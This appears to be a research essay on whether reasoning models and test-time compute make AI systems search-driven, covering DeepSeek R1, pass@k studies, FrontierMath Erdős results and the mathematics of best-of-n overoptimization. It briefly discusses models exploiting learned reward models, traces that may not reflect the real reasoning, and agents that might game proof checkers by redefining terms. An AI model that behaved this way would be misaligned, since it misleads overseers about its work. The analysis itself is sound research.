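Researchers first taught models to write out searches by giving them examples. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes Stream of Search, a 2024 project that turned depth-first and breadth-first searches into text and trained a model on the text. Later projects added an explicit command to backtrack, or converted Monte Carlo tree searches into traces with mistakes and recoveries. Unlike the network in expert iteration, these models learned from the steps of the search, including the steps that failed.

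The Chinese company DeepSeek got similar-looking traces without such examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, with rewards only for a correct final answer and the required format. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and training made the better ones more likely. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its responses grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on and rose sharply after step 8,000.

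These word counts are weak evidence of search. Longer responses contain more of most words, and DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, around the time "wait" surged. The finished model, R1, provides stronger evidence because it wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. A model that keeps trying until an answer passes its checks would behave this way, but harder problems may also just need longer solutions.

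DeepSeek also tried to build an explicit tree search modelled on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It had the model split answers into steps, used a learned value model to guide a search over those steps, and trained both models on the results. Repeating this cycle did not keep improving the system, for two reasons. There are far more ways to continue a piece of text than moves in chess, so DeepSeek limited the number of continuations at each step, and the search could then get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. The search also relied on the value model at every step, and it was hard to train one that judged partial reasoning accurately. DeepSeek adds that tree search can still help at answer time, and that its failure does not show the approach cannot work.

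This is mixed evidence for the SEARCH premise. The designed search did not scale up, while rewarding correct answers produced traces that contain attempts, checks and reversals. But developers can read the scores that a separate value model assigns, and there may be no such score when the evaluation happens inside a trace.

### The habits a model starts with

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for four behaviors in traces:

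- verification, or checking intermediate results
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that is failing
- subgoal setting, or splitting a problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the desired result

The first two match parts of a search directly. The other two help find better candidates, so fewer are needed. This is much like the efficient planning that Wentworth describes.

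The experiment used Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 but with a different target each time. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started out poor at the game and went through the same reinforcement learning. Qwen reached about 60 percent accuracy, and Llama only about 30. Before the training, Qwen had shown all four behaviors more often than Llama.

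To test whether this difference mattered, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on example traces that contained the behaviors. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen had. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well, as long as they showed the same behaviors. Placeholder text of the same length left Llama at about 30 to 35 percent, so extra length alone did not help.

When the examples contained all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. This is the best evidence here that reasoning training favors search-like behavior, because the researchers changed the behavior and performance changed with it. The task was a number puzzle that is hard to solve without trial and error, so backtracking may help less on other tasks.

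### New solutions or likelier ones

Gandhi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviors that already appear in successful attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether it gives a model any new solutions. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

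$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds only 2 percent of the time therefore has a 99.4 percent chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models (the versions from before this training) overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems in 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely solved and found valid reasoning for 24 of them.

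They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. They also find that a base model would have been quite likely to write the trained model's solutions. This second finding is less convincing because the test covered only two competition problems and averaged the likelihood over every token, so a long solution could score well even if one decisive step was very unlikely. Unlike reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's traces extended the range of problems a model could solve.

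Pass@k describes a kind of search outside the model, in which the model makes many attempts and a perfect checker picks out a correct one. Reinforcement learning seems to amortize this search by moving some of its benefit into the first attempt. The reasoning traces may still contain search, because a trained model could backtrack more reliably without solving any problem that its base model couldn't solve in 256 tries. Yue and colleagues cite several studies that trace reflective behavior back to base models, and they found it themselves in base-model solutions to some of the hardest AIME problems.

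Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but dispute what it means. Training usually makes about eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model can almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256 much. The extra training can still make the model's attempts more alike, which hurts performance on other problems. In their experiment, training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised the success rate of single attempts only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

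When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Under ordinary training, the model also solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it stopped solving a larger number. Some of these gains may still come from raising the probability of solutions the base model could already produce, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

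*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) provides stronger evidence of new abilities. It tested whether a model that reads images could navigate mazes. The base model never solved mazes of at least five steps and two turns, even with 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10 percent of mazes with two turns. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning also depends on when it is applied. Applying it early in training improved the model's results with both one attempt and 32 attempts. Applying it after the model had been trained on worked solutions to the same questions slightly reduced its success with 32 attempts.

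There may also be a middle position. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning combines simple skills into longer chains of reasoning that the base model never produced. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites evidence of such combinations but says it is unclear how far models can learn completely new skills. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close a task is to the limit of what the base model can do, which seems the most reasonable reading of these results.

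### How thorough the search is

A systematic search keeps track of what it has tried and doesn't abandon a line of reasoning without a reason. Chain-of-thought traces often don't meet this standard. DeepSeek reports that R1's reasoning is sometimes not thorough, or becomes "trapped in incorrect logic paths". R1 solved 79.8 percent of AIME problems on an average attempt, but 90 percent at least once in 64 attempts. So for some problems, success depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to start with. Given enough time, a systematic search would depend on this much less, because it would eventually leave a bad line and try others.

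Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, describe a common form of this failure, in which each step after an early mistake fits the one before it, so the reasoning looks coherent while it builds on the error. They conclude that a long trace is not enough to show that a system controls its own problem-solving. DeepSeek's early experiments with smaller models support this conclusion. The responses got longer, but the models tended to repeat themselves and did not reason more accurately.

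A trace also contains relatively few candidates. R1 wrote 8,793 tokens on an average competition problem, which would allow fewer than 90 attempts even if each took only 100 tokens. That is far fewer than in AlphaZero's search and far from the very many plans that the SEARCH premise describes, although developers can also run many traces in parallel.

### What evaluates the candidates

In the Game of 24, the task provides an exact test for a finished solution, which is whether the numbers make 24. The model also relies on a learned sense of which partial solutions look promising, as when it gives up on 10, 13 and 13. If that sense is wrong, the model may waste time or miss a solution, but the error does little damage because a wrong answer still fails the exact test.

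Most of the evidence on reasoning models comes from tasks like this. DeepSeek used rules to reward R1-Zero's answers, partly because it had found that models learn to exploit learned reward models. The rules scored the final answer and its format, not the model's running comments on its own progress. Those comments are probably useful to the extent that they predict success. If so, the model's estimate of how promising an approach is works like a value function. That estimate can be quite accurate about what leads to a correct answer without representing what is worth achieving.

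An assistant planning a trip to Lisbon can check the total against the budget and the dates against the calendar, but it has to judge for itself whether a quiet hotel is better than a central one. If it compares several itineraries on such points, it is using its values, or something like them, as the evaluator. No exact check follows that judgment, so an error in it can decide which itinerary the user gets.

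One task in Tree of Thoughts had no correct answer to test for. GPT-4 had to write four paragraphs, each ending with a given sentence, and Yao and colleagues had the model compare its own plans and vote for the best. DeepSeek's final model, R1, was also trained partly with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning. Results from mathematics are therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves when its own evaluations decide the outcome.

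### What the text may leave out

All of this assumes that the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Cai and colleagues warn that a chain of thought can be fluent and consistent without affecting the answer. If training rewarded responses that included failed attempts, a model could learn to write out a search it did not perform. For example, it might settle on 13 − 9 = 4 in its hidden activations and still write out a failed attempt with 4 + 9 first.

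A model can also evaluate candidates without writing the evaluation down. Early in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one solution after another without explaining why each failed, and stopped when it found the right one. It must still have been checking its attempts somehow. If hidden activations can also support backtracking, as Cui and Ye claim for Huginn, a trace could leave out whole candidates as well.

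A model's written reasoning may not match its actual reasoning, and this weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. Tree of Thoughts is a search regardless of what happens inside GPT-4, because an ordinary program keeps the candidates and selects among them, though GPT-4's stated reasons for a rating may not be the real ones. DeepSeek's word counts are affected most, since a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything. Gandhi and colleagues used another language model to find the four behaviors in the text, so they would undercount checks that the model didn't write down. Their main result is less affected, because changing the written examples changed how much the model later improved. Pass@k counts correct answers, so it doesn't depend on whether the traces are accurate, but the claim that trained models use the base model's reasoning is based partly on the text.

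On hard problems, the text probably carries some of the intermediate results, because a single forward pass is too short for a long computation. But it could carry them without describing the evaluation accurately.

Researchers could test whether a model's written verdicts help steer its search by changing one in a trace, for example from "this can't reach 24" to "this looks promising", and seeing whether the model pursues that line. If the model drops the line anyway, the evaluation guiding the search would be happening outside the written verdict.

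## Whether test-time compute will make frontier AI more search-driven

Since reasoning models appeared, AI systems have used much more test-time compute, which is computation used to answer a query rather than to train the model. Some of it goes to search, but a system can also use it to work through one long solution or complete a larger task without comparing any plans. An increase in test-time compute supports the SEARCH premise only where the system uses it to compare more plans.

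### Four ways to spend test-time compute

The numbers of candidates in this table are rough, because they vary a lot between systems.

| Method | Are candidates compared? | What scores them | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| One longer trace | Sometimes, one after another | The model's own judgment, or a test it can run | A few, perhaps dozens |
| Parallel samples | Yes, as complete answers | An exact checker, a reward model, a model acting as judge, or a vote | Two to several hundred |
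| Outside tree or evolutionary search | Yes, as partial solutions or successive versions | A value model or scoring program, sometimes with an exact test at the end | Dozens to many thousands |
| Cooperating agents | Often not, because each has its own task | Whatever the coordinating agent uses to accept work | Often one per task |

A longer trace gives a model room for more attempts, but it may just contain one long argument, whereas parallel sampling always produces several candidates. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* in each of two runs, but eight across both. To benefit from the second run, a user would need some way to tell which answers were right. Some commercial products now sample in parallel automatically. Google described its Deep Think mode in 2025 as exploring many ideas at once. Laboratories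 have published little about how many candidates such modes generate or how they select among them.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, runs a tree search outside the trained network that guides it, as AlphaZero does. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, but it needed up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six. If the network misjudges a partial proof, the search loses time, but Lean still rejects a false proof.

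DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses evolutionary search to improve programs. People supply a starting program and a function that scores any version of it. Language models propose changes, the function scores the results, and the best versions become examples for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Similar methods have spread to other tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition in abstract puzzles, says the defining theme of 2025 was the "refinement loop", which repeatedly improves a program for one task using a feedback signal.

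Cooperating agents usually divide up the work. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport describes ordinary agent swarms as a way of managing prompts, in which one loop splits a step into smaller ones and sends each to another loop. If one agent finds flights to Lisbon and another finds hotels, they are working on a single plan. The system would be searching if ten agents each planned the whole trip and a coordinator chose the best plan. The philosopher Toby Ord mentions two large swarms from OpenAI in 2026, one with 1,200 agents, and treats it as an open question how their power grows with the number of agents.

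### Effort settings and memory

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has effort settings that control how much it reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how it performed at six settings on turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out. ARC Prize used two harnesses, the software that connects the model to a game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

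| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning effort generally helped a lot, although Astra did better with none than with low effort. With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference. The gap between the harnesses probably comes from keeping earlier reasoning rather than from comparing more candidates, since the Provider Adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens on games that Astra solved with both harnesses. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, benefited similarly. The two settings in OpenAI's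 *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) were retaining reasoning and compressing the conversation.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used on average 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the median person who finished the level, so it also didn't solve the games by trying large numbers of moves. It could have compared moves in its reasoning before making them, but the scores don't show whether it did.

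In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and the model wrote search algorithms and planners for individual games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened in the game. A model that compares few plans in its reasoning can become part of a system that compares millions by writing a search program, as the Lisbon assistant does.

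### What a fixed budget buys on unsolved problems

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has tested current models on much harder problems. Its *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours, and only a proof or disproof in Lean counted. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

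Astra's prices were not yet public, so its attempts ran with nearly twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by leaving out a disproof that cost $405. That disproof is some evidence that more spending helps, and they found further evidence in a less systematic set of attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups. Astra solved two conjectures in the benchmark run for about $20,000 and five over all the attempts for more than $220,000, so solving two and a half times as many took roughly eleven times the spending.

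Repeated attempts helped on a few problems near the limit of the model's ability, but for most problems a handful of further tries made no difference. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four, but it solved each of two others only once in three attempts. On 56 of the conjectures it never solved, 172 attempts produced nothing. The six disproofs seem to contain three distinct arguments, as do the four proofs, so the attempts did explore somewhat different paths.

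By October 29, 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these came from a set of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The count does not show how much search was used to find them. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announcements of AI mathematics often leave out the failures, the number of attempts and the cost, and without those nobody can tell whether a result came from a better model or a longer search.

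### Reasons to expect more search

Ord thinks future progress will depend on much more test-time compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* argues that a performance gain that takes 100 times as much test-time compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. The main evidence is two charts OpenAI published for o1, an early reasoning model. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, 100 times the test-time compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half the gain.

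At that rate, ten times the training would replace about three times the computation at answer time. In Hex, Jones found that ten times the training replaced about fifteen times the search. The difference may arise partly because Jones's networks learned from search at every move, while reinforcement learning for language models mostly rewards final answers.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises caution about the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on their computation axes, and better training methods could change the slope considerably. Ord's argument is also mostly about longer traces, so even if he is right, models might write far more for each answer without considering many more plans.

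Automatic, exact checkers are a better reason to expect more search. When a program can check whether an answer is correct, developers can generate thousands of candidates and ignore the bad ones. Adamczewski and Bloom contrast this with First Proof, another test of AI on research mathematics, which needed thirty expert referees to review 39 written proofs. Lean checks proofs automatically, so nobody has to read the failed ones. At $300 per attempt and a success rate of 3 percent, a solution costs about $10,000 on average. Adamczewski and Bloom think this may be a modest price for solving an important open problem.

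Software has similar checkers in automated tests, although these cover only some of the ways a program could go wrong. There may also be enough hardware to run a very large number of attempts in parallel. According to a report by Jason Li, listed on Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models.

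### Whether the cost will limit it

Developers pay for test-time compute every time someone uses a model. Ord argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that people extrapolate the length of tasks AI can do without asking what the work costs. For a model that can complete half of the tasks that take a person two hours, he calculates an hourly cost by dividing the cost of one such task by two. He found moderate evidence that this hourly cost is rising exponentially for the most capable models. If so, the latest abilities might be too expensive to use widely.

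Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, came to the opposite conclusion. It compared the cost of running an AI on a task with what a person would charge to do it. For the longest tasks that each frontier model could complete half the time, it found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost did not rise from one model to the next. With AI spending capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, the length of these tasks still doubled about every three months, only slightly slower than without the cap.

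Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains why rising inference costs may be a misleading sign of more search. A model can use more compute on the same task, or it can take on a larger task that would take anyone longer. An assistant that plans a three-month tour will write more than one that plans a week in Lisbon, even if each considers only one itinerary. Only extra compute on the same task could be a sign of more search, and even then it might go towards a single, more careful attempt.

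Meanwhile, the price of any given ability is falling. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that it falls five- to tenfold a year. On one mathematics benchmark, a model from April 2025 used 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent, and one from December 2025 used 5 million. The newer model's price per token was higher, so the total price fell only about threefold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found rapidly falling prices for fixed levels of performance, although much of the progress at the frontier came from more expensive models.

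Falling prices could lead to more search, because the same money buys more candidates. But prices are falling partly because models need fewer steps to reach an answer, which suggests they are searching less. Prices may not fall smoothly either, and Epoch AI warns that, if current trends continue, computing power will probably soon run short for agents that work with very long contexts. Cost seems more likely to determine which problems justify a large search than to prevent search altogether.

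### Exact checkers and learned scores

Most questions have no exact checker, even in mathematics. Two earlier benchmarks of unsolved problems include only problems whose solution is an object that a program can test, such as a graph or an algorithm. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement. The checking programs can also be wrong. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from one of these benchmarks because their checking programs might not have recognized correct solutions reliably enough. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a mathematician must confirm any solution that a program accepts before it counts in the headline results.

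Lean can check general proofs, but only against the formal statement someone has written. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes this point about ten results that OpenAI announced in August. The computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom give an example from earlier work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose proof-search agent resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. One of the problems used the word "density" without specifying which kind. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another. Lean checked both proofs correctly, but it could not determine which definition Erdős meant. Under a third definition, the problem is still open.

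The FrontierMath Erdős checker also stops an agent from redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or from adding the conclusion as an assumption. It accepts a proof only if the statement and every definition it depends on match a trusted copy, and the proof uses no axioms beyond three standard ones. Errors of meaning can therefore arise mainly in the trusted statement itself. AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements. Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warned that errors might remain. If an error made a conjecture easy to prove, a wide search would probably find it quickly.

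People can deal with this kind of error because the statement is usually short, an expert can read it before the search begins, and a suspiciously easy proof is a reason to check the statement again. A learned evaluator has none of these advantages, because its errors lie in millions of parameters and may affect inputs nobody has thought of.

*Motus2* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that searches using a learned evaluator. A single network proposes short sequences of movements, predicts what the robot's cameras would then see, and estimates how far the predicted result would advance the task. In best-of-n planning, the robot carries out the sequence with the highest estimate, without any prior check on that estimate, then observes the real result and plans again.

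The estimates come from recordings of successful and failed attempts. For a segment of length $\Delta t$ that starts at time $t$ in a successful recording of length $T$, the training target is

$$r_t = \frac{\Delta t}{T - t}.$$

Segments from failed attempts get the same number with a minus sign. A clumsy movement therefore counts as progress if the attempt succeeded, and a good movement counts as a setback if the attempt failed. These errors may average out over many recordings, but the evaluator could still give high scores to some movements for reasons unrelated to their quality. Replanning after every sequence limits the effect of such errors, because the robot soon observes where its prediction was wrong.

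Drawing more samples does not remove errors that all the samples share. Cai and colleagues call these systematic errors and distinguish them from random errors, which tend to cancel. If ten copies of the Lisbon assistant all overrate hotels with good photographs, a vote among them will confirm the mistake. Several agents can check one another's work, but they may share an error too, especially if they run on the same model.

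### How training turns search back into policy

Even where search works well, its results can become training data. Developers can train a smaller or later model to imitate good reasoning traces from a strong model, which is called distillation. The new model may then need only one attempt where the old one needed many. Expert iteration did this for board games, and distillation does something similar for language models, often without tree search.

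Bi and colleagues compared using an evaluator's scores for planning with using the same evaluator's scores for training. They tested a robot 20 times on placing a phone and 20 times on using several fingers to handle objects.

| Version of Motus2 | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 65.0% |
| With best-of-n planning | 67.5% |
| With training on the scores | 72.5% |
| With both | 75.0% |

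Training helped more than planning and added no search when the robot acted. But planning added only one success in 40 trials and training added three, so the difference could easily be chance. Bi and colleagues point out that planning only selects among the movements the policy already proposes, while training changes what it proposes. A better policy therefore gives the search better candidates, so training need not make search useless. In this small test, planning raised the success rate by 2.5 percentage points both before and after training.

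Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities. Distillation also relies on solved examples, which don't exist for problems nobody has solved. Search is therefore likely to remain useful for problems at the limit of what models can do, while later models learn to produce its successful answers without searching. In 2028, an assistant may plan a week in Lisbon in one attempt but search through thousands of candidate proofs to try to settle a conjecture.

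Frontier systems will probably become more search-driven in mathematics and programming. For tasks without a reliable checker, the evidence suggests that they will rely more on longer traces and more agents with separate jobs than on choosing among very many complete plans. The SEARCH premise is therefore most plausible in mathematics and programming, where the scorer is least like an AI's values. The exception to watch for is a system that uses a learned judge to rank many plans in areas such as business strategy, where a high-scoring plan could be carried out before anyone knows whether it is good.

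### Signs of a shift

Epoch AI suggests measuring how the number of solved Erdős problems grows with the budget per attempt and with the number of attempts. To separate the effect of search from that of longer reasoning, researchers could give one model the same total budget in several forms, such as one $3,000 attempt, ten $300 attempts, and a guided search that compares partial proofs. If the guided search solved more problems than the other methods, and its lead widened as the budget grew, developers would have a strong reason to build more search into their systems.

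The most relevant test for the argument about AI values would use tasks that have no exact checker. Researchers could have a learned evaluator pick the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 plans, then ask people to judge the picks without knowing how many plans each was chosen from. If the picks kept improving as the number of plans increased, laboratories would probably adopt wider search for open-ended work, and the number of candidates they report for tasks of the same size would rise.

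If models shifted towards learned policies, extra computation on the same task would help them less. A new model would do as well in one attempt as its predecessor did in hundreds, and switching off parallel sampling would barely lower its scores. Researchers would need to look for this pattern on tasks that models still often fail. Effort had little effect on Astra's scores with the Provider Adapter, but those scores were nearly perfect and had almost no room to improve.

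## The mathematics of selecting plans by an imperfect score

Whether a wider search for a Lisbon itinerary helps or does harm depends on what kind of mistakes the evaluator makes. To find out which kinds make the SELECTION premise true, write a plan's score $U$ as its true value $V$ plus an evaluation error $X$:

$$U = V + X.$$

Best-of-n draws $n$ plans from a source such as a language model and keeps the one with the highest $U$. For best-of-n, the weak form of SELECTION is that the winner's $X$ tends to be positive, and the strong form is that the winner's $V$ eventually falls as $n$ grows.

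### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed with almost no assumptions that people who choose the option with the highest score should expect disappointment, even if no single score is biased. The chosen option's score is at least as high as the score of the option that is really best, because the chooser took the highest score. The best option's score equals its true value on average, and that true value is at least as high as the chosen option's. So the chosen option's score is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and usually higher.

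*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which every option is worth 0 and the errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 1. With three options, the winner's score is too high by about 0.85 on average, and with thirty by about 2. The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their own simulation covers three options whose true values are spaced Δ apart. At Δ = 1, the winner's score is too high by 0.54 on average, and the winner is the best option 73 percent of the time. At Δ = 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98 percent.

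Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. Before comparing the options, the chooser combines each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls unusually high estimates down. If all the estimates are equally reliable, this doesn't change their order, so the chooser picks the same option but is less surprised by the result.

The order can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to about 20 coins, and the highest of them is 60. All nine of these boxes hold 45 coins, so the label of 60 is the largest overestimate, and the box labeled 50 is the best choice. Alex Turner has used the same reasoning to argue that an agent aware of the optimizer's curse would distrust its own most impressive plans.

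### How hard best-of-n selects

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process favors high-scoring options over those it would otherwise have produced. Researchers often measure it by KL divergence, which compares a new distribution $P$ with a reference distribution $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For best-of-n, $Q$ is the distribution the n plans are sampled from, and $P$ is the distribution of the highest-scoring plan among them.

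To calculate it, rank all possible plans by score and give each a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile, while the highest of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is then

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comes to 1.4 nats for ten plans, 3.6 for a hundred, 5.9 for a thousand and 8.2 for ten thousand. The formula does not include the evaluator's accuracy, so the same pressure can lead to very different results.

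The formula is only an upper bound, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved, though many papers treat it as exact. Its derivation assumes that no single output has a noticeable share of the probability. Suppose a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Best-of-$n$ can at most pick the better one every time, so its divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with $n$. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same output twice among its $n$ drafts, which is usually true of long texts. The error appears when the top-scoring output is fairly common and $n$ is large enough to find it repeatedly.

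### An evaluator with ordinary noise

Suppose true values and errors are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator is then poor, because its errors are as large as the real differences between plans. If $m_n$ is the average highest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner's average score is $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$. Value and error contribute equally to a high score, so each makes up half of it:

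$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{chosen}}] = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

| Plans compared | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | True value with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The optimizer's curse gets worse down the table, since the gap between score and true value grows from 1.1 to 2.7. But the true value keeps rising, so the strong form of SELECTION is false here. Even with errors ten times as large as the differences in value, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans would have an average true value of about 0.3, still better than a random plan.

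### An evaluator with one blind spot

Now suppose the evaluator scores 999 of every 1,000 plans exactly right, and the true values of those 999 again follow the standard normal distribution. The remaining plan in each 1,000 has a true value of −5 but a score of +10. In the Lisbon example, it could be the itinerary with the invented hotel.

An ordinary plan almost never scores anywhere near 10, so the flawed plan wins whenever it is among the candidates. The chance that it is absent is $0.999^n$, which gives

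$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{chosen}}] = 0.999^n\, m_n - 5\left(1 - 0.999^n\right).$$

| Plans compared | Search depth with ten options per step | Chance of choosing the flawed plan | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 10% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | 4 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | −5.0 |

The true value peaks at about 1.9 when the system compares roughly 50 plans. Beyond that point, the score keeps rising while the true value falls, which is called overoptimization. With more than about 500 plans, the search does worse than picking a plan at random.

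The depths in the table are calculated as if each line of play or sequence of bookings were an independent draw, but real ones are not independent. Lines that share their early steps also share errors, so a search might miss the flaw entirely or find it in thousands of lines at once.

If the flawed plan is a single output, the KL formula fails here at large $n$. A system that always chose the flawed plan would have a divergence of $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats, and best-of-n cannot much exceed that. A cap of 7 nats would therefore still allow the worst possible result.

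### Why the more accurate evaluator does worse

By the usual measures, the evaluator with the blind spot is much better than the noisy one. Its scores have a correlation of 0.89 with true value, compared with 0.71 for the noisy evaluator. It misorders about 0.2 percent of random pairs of plans, compared with 25 percent for the noisy evaluator. A developer comparing them on an ordinary test set would therefore choose the evaluator with the blind spot, which leads to disaster under strong search.

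The two evaluators differ in the average true value of plans at each score, $\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u]$. For the noisy evaluator this average is $u/2$, so a higher score always means a higher average true value. For the evaluator with the blind spot it equals $u$ across the range of ordinary plans, then drops to −5 at a score of 10. As $n$ grows, the winning plan's score rises. Search does harm if it reaches scores where the average true value falls, and a test on typical plans gives almost no information about those scores.

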